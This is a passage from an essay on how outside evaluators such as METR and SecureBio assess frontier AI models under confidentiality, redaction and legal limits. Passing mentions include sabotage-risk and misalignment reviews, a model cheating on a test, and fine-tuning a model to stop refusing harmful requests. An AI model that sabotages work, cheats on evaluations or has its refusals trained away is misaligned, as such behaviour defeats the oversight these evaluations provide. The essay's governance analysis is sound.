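Another review, in November, found a public sentence that was accurate but unhelpful. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa reported in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the company was less certain in private. The central estimate in the unpublished version was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed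 this factor of 2 overall".

METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. That is indeed less than two, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more, which seems right.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepts the company's conclusion that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models that existed on 15 July. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Nobody who had read only the public version could have made this comparison, which is probably the best argument for summary reports. A university researcher who refused all confidentiality would never have seen the private version, and one who accepted confidentiality under OpenAI's supplier terms would have needed permission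 to mention that version.

### Checking what a company has blacked out

An assessor can also judge whether a company had good reasons for its redactions. Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work contained five, each with a footnote giving the reason. METR read the hidden passages and considered four things:

1. It looked at the general nature and extent of the redactions.
2. It asked whether it agreed with the reason that Anthropic had given publicly.
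3. It weighed the company's legitimate interests against society's interest in openness.
4. It checked whether the hidden text mattered to any of its own disagreements with the report.

Anthropic attributed four of the cuts to intellectual property. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic attributed the fifth cut to "public safety reasons", which METR would have labelled "public safety and operational security reasons". METR concluded that publishing the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without helping the public much, though the company could have released part of one passage with little downside. METR (2025) had also found the redactions in an earlier Anthropic report justified on balance.

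These checks partly separate dangerous details from trade secrets. Readers still have to trust METR, but its corrections to the labels suggest that it read the passages critically.

Conclusions that rest on private correspondence are harder for readers to check. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions about the sabotage report, and some answers led METR to withdraw a criticism. For example, METR had objected that Anthropic dismissed one test result as unreliable without giving the score. Anthropic confirmed privately that the score was low, and METR dropped the objection. METR marked such points as resolved by private correspondence, so readers can see where they are relying on METR's word, but they cannot tell whether another specialist would have accepted the answer.

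The exchange can also help the developer. During the 2025 review, METR's follow-up questions led Anthropic to notice miscommunications among its staff about how its training methods might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. A journal referee who sees only a finished manuscript would be unlikely to discover such miscommunications.

### How METR produced the Frontier Risk Report

In its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR had more independence from the companies than it did in these reviews. It was assessing several companies rather than responding to one company's argument. According to METR, the process worked as follows:

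1. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to take part in a pilot. Each could withdraw silently until it had approved some non-public information for publication.
2. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March.
3. They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly the technology was progressing.
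4. METR wrote a private report for each company.
5. The companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose. They could also require METR to make a fact anonymous.
6. METR wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve.
7. A week before the planned publication date, METR sent them a draft as a courtesy. It made minor corrections and added some information in response to their comments.
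8. METR published the report with a redaction statement.

In its redaction statement, METR told readers that, except where it noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. This reassures readers more than silence would, because a decisive fact could be missing without notice only if METR had lied or been badly mistaken.

The process also avoids release embargoes. METR assessed companies rather than particular models and intends to repeat this periodically, so it does not have to wait for a launch. The public can therefore learn something about models that a company uses internally and never releases.

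An academic could accept much of this arrangement, in which the company would approve particular facts, the author would control the argument, and the draft would go out for comment with a fixed publication date. Most of the universities whose rules were compared earlier would probably object less to these terms than to the company approving the whole text before publication. There would still be a problem if the company counted every model answer as a fact it had to approve.

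### What METR gave up to get this access

METR described the weaknesses of the pilot candidly. The most serious is that companies had the right to leave silently. Readers know that four companies took part, but if a fifth had joined and then left, METR could not have announced it. A company that expected an embarrassing report could easily leave, so the companies that stayed may have been those with the least to fear. Anthropic's reviews have the opposite arrangement, in which the company holds a veto but everyone knows that the review is happening. That may be the better safeguard against suppression.

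METR also decided for itself which redactions were important enough to mention. Companies removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not flag every such cut. This is reasonable if the only question is whether METR's conclusions hold, but another researcher might have needed one of those details for a different question.

METR limited its criticism too. It pushed back on redactions only when they seemed important, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A careful academic would also omit a claim she couldn't defend, but usually not to stay on good terms with the people she was studying. METR says it stands by its conclusions despite these compromises.

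A reader commented below METR's summary that "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." This is a fair criticism of voluntary testing, even though METR could afford to quarrel with a developer. In August 2026 it reported that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

### The assessment with most of its evidence removed

METR's next large exercise examined a single company in more depth. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic shared data on training, computing power and the benchmark scores of internal models, as well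 as forecasts of how a future model would perform.

According to the redaction statement that opens METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR added that some cuts were difficult even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden.

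The table below compares this assessment with three of METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

| Published | Subject | Anthropic's power over the text | What Anthropic had METR remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Redaction and veto | Detail in one minor criticism |
| May 2026 | Risk from automated research | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
| 20 October 2026 | Risk from misaligned models | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
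| 5 November 2026 | Speed of Anthropic's research | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic made its largest cuts to the report for which METR disclosed no veto, probably because METR had seen far more confidential information for that report. For the 20 October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, and they called their work "relatively lightweight". A company has little to remove from a report by an assessor who saw little confidential information. An academic negotiating a contract should therefore ask about the definition of confidential information as well as the veto, because a company can remove more from a report with a narrow veto over the facts than with a broad veto it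 never uses.

Readers also can't tell from the redaction statement whether Anthropic withheld the evidence for safety or commercial reasons. Anyone who thinks AI is advancing dangerously fast has a safety reason to keep methods of speeding it up from other developers, but a company competing with those developers also has a commercial reason to do so. Anthropic could at least set a date for releasing the evidence.

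### What "about twice as fast" can support

METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. According to Bot Mutiny, part of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. By this measure, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times faster than before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

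The result depends on how one analyses the scores. METR tried other reasonable methods and got figures between 1.1 and 2.9, which would mean that Anthropic fitted between about 13 months and almost three years of progress at its earlier pace into one year. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. To explain this gap, METR considered that Anthropic's older scores may have understated how good its models were, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

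Because METR published these alternatives, an outsider can judge how fragile the estimate is. But other conclusions depend on evidence that readers can't examine:

| Claim | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| METR's assessors thought a doubling was likely | Rely on it as an accurate account of their judgement |
| Benchmark progress was about 1.9 times faster | Compare it with METR's other estimates and with scores of public models |
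| AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration | Treat it as an informed guess, as METR did |
| No bottleneck is likely to stop further acceleration | Note it, but not test it, because Anthropic redacted the analysis |

A government could reasonably use the doubling as one planning scenario. Treating "80 percent" as a measurement in a forecast would be much riskier, because someone who disagreed could not find out which assumption to change.

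The point about bottlenecks comes from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where "RSI" means recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves itself. Mowshowitz suspects that METR had a stronger case than it could print. That may well be true, but readers should be wary of this reasoning. If they assume that hidden evidence can only strengthen a conclusion, they will find a report more persuasive the more a company removes from it. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it.

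Mowshowitz also notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had not accelerated, apart from one jump. The scores of internal models make that argument much harder to defend. Anthropic let METR publish private evidence that changed what an outsider could reasonably believe, and did so without revealing how it had trained the models.

### Should the public have to trust the assessor?

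A January 2026 proposal for auditing AI companies makes the best case for relying on assessors. It argues that publication alone can't show whether a developer is trustworthy, because many details are legitimately confidential and require expertise to interpret. Auditors would get deep, secure access and verify the company's claims on everyone's behalf. They would also state how thorough the audit was, using a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest is for a time-limited audit of a system, while the highest requires continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

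Such a scale would help people who read a conclusion without its data. At present, "METR agrees that the risk is low" could be based on a few weeks with one document or eleven weeks inside the company, and a hurried reader may not notice the difference. The scale would help less in judging whether the auditor reasoned well, which is mainly what a journal referee tries to determine.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this approach is premature. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, says the science of how people might lose control of AI is very young. Companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or reject, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. An auditor would have to use personal judgement, and Cotra thinks people can't develop safety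 standards from judgements whose basis they can't see.

The comparison with company accounts supports Cotra. An accountant can certify a company's accounts without publishing every invoice because other accountants would apply broadly the same rules. METR's staff had no such rules for estimating the speed of progress from training data and interviews. There is more reason to let other specialists see the evidence when even the people with full access find it ambiguous.

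As a middle option between publishing everything and trusting one organisation, a developer could let a second team, including some academics, read the redacted evidence under an NDA and publish whether it agreed with the first team's interpretation. The second team would not need to run its own tests or have access to a model that the company had already withdrawn. Both teams could make the same mistake, especially if they moved in the same circles, but readers would no longer have to take a single team's interpretation on trust.

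### What a legislature received

On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic to ask why it had redacted METR's report. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. The company would not give the committee the full report or the omitted evidence. It accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and said it was still assessing the trade-off.

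Anthropic's reply was frank, but its reason was a stronger argument against publishing the evidence, which would give it to competitors, than against letting a few legislators or their advisers read it in confidence. The company may also have worried about leaks, or about other parliaments asking for the same thing. The committee had about as much evidence as any member of the public.

A body with legal powers could demand the evidence. Mowshowitz endorsed a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the US Congress should subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena might give Congress the evidence but would not make it available to researchers, and legislators would need specialists to explain it.

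### Could a summary report count as scholarship?

Some summary reports are already close to scholarship. In its May review, METR sets out an argument, quotes the claims it disputes and explains its objections. A specialist in survey design could judge most of the review without seeing anything confidential. It resembles a published referee's report, and a university department could reasonably give its authors some credit.

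A promotion committee would find it harder to give credit for the November assessment. The committee could assess the benchmark analysis, but not the judgement that METR based on redacted evidence. That judgement is closer to expert testimony, which people accept partly because of the witness's reputation, and a junior academic has less of one.

Summary reports also vary in whether their citations credit individuals. METR's review of 20 October names Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes and supplies a citation that credits them, but the suggested citation for the November assessment names only METR. Someone who spent eleven weeks on that assessment would get little visible credit when others cited it.

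Evaluators can make a report more useful to scholars without revealing secrets. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends explaining which opportunities or risks a test concerns and what kind of user it is meant to represent, so that readers can judge whether the method suited the purpose. For example, a report on whether a model helps novices should specify whether the participants were schoolchildren or graduate chemists. The institute also accepts that evaluators should withhold some hazardous material, as the UK AI Security Institute notes in its description of the advice.

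Publishing the method separately would also help. METR (2026) treats its own methods, tasks and software as less sensitive than information about unreleased models, and eventually publishes much of this work. A university team could write an ordinary paper about a new test, using public models, and issue a short report on how the private model performed. Referees would then examine the part that other researchers could reuse. The short report would be a public service rather than the main product of the research, so the team's careers would depend less on a company's redactions.

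### Do standards and laws secure publication?

So far, standards and laws have done more to make developers publish their own summaries than to let outside assessors publish evidence. AEF-1, the most relevant voluntary standard, covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. METR reports that its staff contributed to it (*Progress Report*, 2025). An assessor can cite AEF-1 in negotiations but cannot force a developer to follow it.

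The EU's code of practice gives regulators more information than it gives the public. A company that signs its safety chapter must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model it covers. The company must attach any available reports by independent outside evaluators, as far as its confidentiality obligations permit, and those evaluators should keep control over publishing their findings. If it used no independent evaluators, it must justify that. The company has to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It may remove sensitive commercial information from that summary. A regulator could therefore receive an outside evaluator's full findings without other scientists seeing them.

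California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but they write the summaries themselves. They may redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security or the public. If they do, they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the redacted information for five years. This description resembles a redaction statement, except that the developer writes it instead of an independent assessor.

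SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they have assessed from models they use only internally. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so an academic can't obtain one by filing a request. The exemption may encourage companies to be more open with the state, but it leaves outside researchers dependent on voluntary reports like METR's.

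New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A framework is a useful description of how a company intends to manage risks, but it does not provide test results.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028 and will address one weakness of METR's pilot, since a company that must be audited every year can't silently drop out. But the audits could still produce very brief public reports. An auditor might establish that a company followed its own safety framework without publishing any evidence about whether the framework was good enough.

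The US federal government's own testing is more opaque. The White House had not released its August testing framework when CBS News reported on it, so outsiders could not tell whether it required anyone to publish results or let a company remove them. In its redaction statements, METR at least tells readers that evidence is missing and whether it mattered. A government that must keep its results secret could publish the same information about its own tests.

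## Can academics contribute without accepting limits on publication?

Academics can do a lot of useful safety work without giving a company any say over their papers. They can write tests that other people run on unreleased models, or they can test models after release. Neither approach gives them access to an unreleased model. Reviewing a company's methods brings them closer to one, but they usually have to sign an NDA. Better contracts and new technology might reduce what that NDA has to cover.

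### Writing a test that someone else runs

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a good example of dividing the work this way. Each question describes a laboratory problem, often with a photograph, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio, a nonprofit, describes how it built the test in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Sixty-eight virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own experience, and other experts reviewed and edited each one. SecureBio then dropped questions that non-experts could answer with a web search, which left 322. It also excluded a small amount of material it considered too hazardous.

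Virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent on the whole test. SecureBio could publish these results freely because the models were public.

The confidential work came later, when SecureBio had access to two snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off. The later snapshot scored 52 percent, better than every human expert who had taken the test. The virologists who wrote the questions contributed to that finding without needing access to GPT-5.5.

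Developers also run the test. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, report that SecureBio licenses its tests to several leading AI companies. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists VCT among the three most common public tests of biological risk, and argues that only benchmarks make it easy to compare companies numerically. A benchmark can therefore influence a company's release decisions even if the researchers who built it would refuse to sign that company's contract.

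### Losing control of the test

Results are easy to compare only if everyone runs the same test in the same way. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives results for an older version of the virology questions, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for only part of a third version.

| Version | Questions | Human experts' average |
|---|---|---|
| Older version in the gpt-oss model card | 350 | 40% |
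| SecureBio's published account | 322, of which 101 need no image | 22.1% |
| Beam report | 279, of which the developer ran the 107 that need no image | 21.1% on those 107 |

A score of 43 percent would be close to the experts' average on the first version and about twice their average on the second. Beam's developer rightly warned readers not to treat its result as a score on the full test, but a reader who saw only the number could easily miss the warning.

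Refusals raise the same scoring problem as cheating did for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the person running the test decides how to count them. A model that refuses 60 of 100 questions and gets 28 of the other 40 right scores 28 percent if refusals count as wrong and 70 percent if they are excluded. This problem occurs in biology testing. On another SecureBio test, about especially dangerous human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 percent of the questions but scored higher than the GPT-5.5 snapshot on the ones it answered.

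An academic can reduce these problems by publishing the test with exact instructions that specify the version of the questions, the number of runs, the tools the model may use and how to score a refusal. A licence could require anyone who reports a score to disclose any departures from the instructions. SecureBio has also built a public dashboard whose scores all come from one standard procedure, so readers can compare a developer's figure with them.

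### Keeping the questions secret

Test questions can leak into a model's training data through the internet, and they can also leak during the test itself. An unreleased model usually runs on the developer's servers, so the developer could record every question a tester sends. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that for this reason the creators of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark tested o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions rather than their fully private set.

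Some developers promise not to keep testers' data. OpenAI, for example, has offered outside testers "zero-data retention where needed". But Bucknall and colleagues doubt that a tester could verify such a promise. Test questions could also end up in training data by accident. An employee might save them for debugging, and someone else might later train a model on the file.

SecureBio published its main paper on VCT but keeps several newer benchmarks private. A university team could likewise hold back most of its questions. This still limits publication, but the authors set the limit themselves and can lift it when they like.

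Holding some questions back can also help detect a leak. Suppose an academic writes 300 questions, gives a random 200 to a developer and keeps the other 100. After release, she runs all 300 on the public model. If it scores 60 percent on the shared questions and 40 percent on the others, the 20-point gap is well outside the margin of error of about 12 points. She would have good reason to suspect that the developer had trained the model on her questions, though she could not tell whether it had done so on purpose.

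### Reviewing the methods instead of the model

Outside reviewers of gpt-oss criticised OpenAI's attempt to retrain the model to be harmful. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time. They trained the model to stop refusing requests, then trained it further on biology or hacking tasks.

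The reviewers were METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois. They received an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data and non-public details of the tests. They also saw transcripts from o4-mini, an earlier model that OpenAI had retrained in a similar way, and had an hour to question the paper's authors. OpenAI wanted only recommendations about catastrophic risk that it could carry out within 14 business days, according to METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025).

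OpenAI counted 22 recommendations and acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. METR counted 17 of its own, six of them urgent. These counts are inconsistent, because subtracting METR's from OpenAI's leaves the other two reviewers with five recommendations in total but six urgent ones. OpenAI and METR may have grouped overlapping suggestions differently.

The review clearly improved the experiment. OpenAI replaced the out-of-date virology test with the 322-question version, though it could use only the 101 questions without images because gpt-oss accepts only text. It added training data on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the skill on which the model was furthest behind human experts. It also wrote a new test based on procedures that scientists had used themselves and that weren't online.

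OpenAI rejected three urgent suggestions from reviewers. One was to drop a test called ProtocolQA from the criteria for judging the model's danger, because it was an imperfect representation of real laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI replied that removing it would leave a major gap. Reasonable experts could disagree about this, and readers can at least see both positions.

METR had less success with its most important request. It asked what results would make OpenAI classify a model as having "High" capability, the level at which it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI first answered that the decision was holistic. It later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them. The retrained model scored below o3 on most of OpenAI's biology tests, and OpenAI judged that it did not reach the High level,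 but outsiders can't tell how close it came without knowing the thresholds.

OpenAI released its paper, its responses to the recommendations and the original model, though not the retrained copies. METR published its own account, but it had signed an NDA and needed OpenAI's approval. OpenAI made METR remove one passage, which compared the published paper with the earlier draft. The passage would have helped readers see what the review had changed. A methods review is therefore better at avoiding the problem of model access than at avoiding limits on publication.

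An academic who wants complete freedom to publish can review only what a company has already published. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* took this approach to Anthropic's judgement that the model could not replace the rare expertise needed to create a novel chemical or biological weapon. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic but noted that only three experts had given feedback on chemical weapons. They also estimated that human participants in one biology task had received two to ten times more resources than the model. If so, the test may have understated the model's ability. The reviewers said they could not be certain without more information, which is the main drawback of working only from public documents.

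### Testing after release

Anyone can test a public model, but the company's terms of service may forbid important tests. A researcher who tries to get a chatbot to explain how to build a weapon can look much like a criminal doing the same thing, and the company may close her account.

In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues published an open letter asking AI companies to make two promises. They explained the proposal in an article for the Knight First Amendment Institute:

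- **Legal safe harbour.** The company would promise not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith. In the United States, this would cover claims under computer hacking law and under the copyright rules against bypassing technical protections.
- **Technical safe harbour.** The company would also promise not to suspend their accounts or otherwise obstruct the research.

Researchers would have to obey the law, protect users' privacy and report flaws under the company's disclosure policy. If a dispute arose, they would have to justify their conduct afterwards. It is harder to distinguish researchers from attackers while the test is still running. The proposal suggests that independent third parties could help by approving researchers in advance or reviewing suspensions.

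More than 350 researchers and advocates signed the letter, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third-party AI research*. OpenAI had already responded to an early draft by extending its legal protection to "academic model safety research". Anthropic and Meta offered less. They protected some security research but reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, studied six developers and found that few had adequate ways to appeal a suspension.

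Companies can now adopt a standard promise to protect good-faith AI research. HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, launched this safe harbour on 20 January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). Under HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a company agrees not to take legal action over such research and to waive any terms of service that would interfere with it. The promise covers only the company's own systems and findings reported while its programme is active. Before starting, a researcher should therefore check whether the developer has adopted the statement.

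Researchers have also gained better access to some models. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) recorded that DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI had made the weights of their best models public. An academic who runs such a model on her own computers doesn't risk having her account suspended, and she can keep exactly the same version for years so that other researchers can repeat her work.

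### What late testing misses

A tester who waits until a model is released can't prevent harm on launch day. She also can't examine snapshots the company has withdrawn or models it uses only internally.

Safeguards may hide what an academic most wants to measure. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but the public can't test that version. Claude Fable 5, the generally available version, sometimes passed biology questions to a less capable model. In August, Anthropic announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that an update had made this about 85 percent less frequent. An academic who tested Fable 5 on biology in July might partly have measured the weaker model, and might get different results from the same questions in September.

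These drawbacks are minor for many subjects. A study of whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice should test the version that patients use, and the researcher can take as long as she needs. But testing after release is a much weaker check on whether a company should have released a model.

### Dividing ownership by contract

In *The Pre/Post-Training Boundary Should Govern IP in Industry-Academia ML Collaborations*, Bergemann, Ghili and Mekel-Bobrov (2026) propose a standard contract based on a rule that Bergemann and colleagues reached after months of negotiation with an online marketplace. The university owns and publishes whatever the company's private data has not influenced, such as model designs, training code, benchmarks and untrained models. The company owns any model trained on its data, but the university may run experiments with that model and publish the findings.

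In AI, "pre-training" normally refers to the first and largest stage of training, but in this contract it means the time before a model learns from the company's private data. A model trained only on public data therefore counts as open science.

The company has 30 days to check a paper for company secrets and may ask for a delay of up to 90 days if something could be patented. It can't object to publishing anything the contract already defines as science. Harvard's policy also allows 30 days to review a paper, so a university should find this fairly easy to accept.

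The rule does not carry over directly to testing. It was designed for teams that build a model together, but a tester starts work after the company has trained its model, so disputes are mainly about the model's answers and scores. A marketplace may not mind if a paper reveals how well its negotiating model performed, but an AI developer may consider an unreleased model's score one of its most valuable secrets. The proposal also has no rule for dangerous findings, and its evidence comes from one collaboration.

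The method behind the rule is still useful. Bergemann and colleagues insist that scientists help write a specific list of what is publishable, because lawyers may not know which items reveal a secret. A testing contract could give the academic her questions, scoring code and analysis from the start, while the developer would keep the model's weights, design and training methods. Scores and ordinary answers would become publishable on a fixed date, and hazardous answers would go to separate review. This would solve much of the problem with OpenAI's supplier terms, which treat all of a tester's findings about an unreleased model as confidential.

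### Tests in which neither side sees the other's secrets

Bucknall and colleagues start from the fact that both sides have something to hide. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to keep private and R_E what the evaluator needs to know. Let P_E and R_M be the same things with the roles reversed. There is a mutual privacy problem when each side needs something that the other wants to hide:

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

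To interpret a model's answers, a university team may need to know how the model was trained, which the developer may consider a trade secret. The developer may want to monitor the team's activity to check that it follows the rules, but would then see the team's secret test questions.

Bucknall and colleagues consider three solutions. One is a trusted intermediary that would see everything and pass each side only what it needs. This requires no new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the same organisation.

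Cryptography might remove the need for that trust. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, so a developer could prove that a model had produced a certain score without disclosing its weights. But the auditing systems that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed were designed on the assumption that the developer could see the whole test. In March 2025 they knew of no method that could prove a developer was not recording a tester's questions.

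The third solution uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip that processes data without letting the machine's owner read it. The developer would load the model, the tester would supply the questions, and only the agreed results would come out. Researchers have demonstrated this, but their version could run only benchmarks and revealed the model's design to the tester. An expert who wants to follow up a surprising answer with a new question would need a far more flexible system.

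Hiding a test from the developer can also make it harder for the developer to help. After an early outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can offer much of this help by giving testers more information, and that independence may be worth some loss of efficiency.

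These solutions would weaken the case for letting the developer approve a tester's paper, because a tester who never sees the developer's secrets can't leak them. But none of them determines who may publish the score.

### Which approach suits an academic?

The table separates contracts from privacy technology because a university could negotiate a better contract today.

| Approach | Speed | Rigour | Freedom to publish |
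|---|---|---|---|
| Public test that others run | Slow to build, then days to run | Others can check the method, but must trust whoever ran it | Full for the test and public models; the runner controls the private score |
| Methods review | Several weeks for gpt-oss | Finds design flaws without an independent run | Limited under an NDA; full if based on public documents |
| Testing after release | No deadline, but too late to affect the launch | Others can repeat it, especially with public weights | Almost full, apart from hazards and terms of service |
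| Narrower contract | Possibly months to negotiate the first time | Depends on the access and testing time | Good for everything the contract lists |
| Mutual-privacy technology | Not ready for routine use | Protects the questions, but has only run benchmarks | Still depends on the contract |

Most academics would do best to write a public test and run it themselves after a model is released. They would get an ordinary paper and credit for it, and could compare the model's score with the one the developer or a specialist firm reported before release. A large difference would give outsiders a specific question to put to the company, though it would not prove that anyone had cheated.

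A methods review is a better use of time for someone who can spare a few weeks and doesn't need a paper from it. Academics who want to study a model without safeguards, or one that the company never releases, still need confidential access. The most practical improvement for them is a narrower contract, which they have to negotiate before they see the model.
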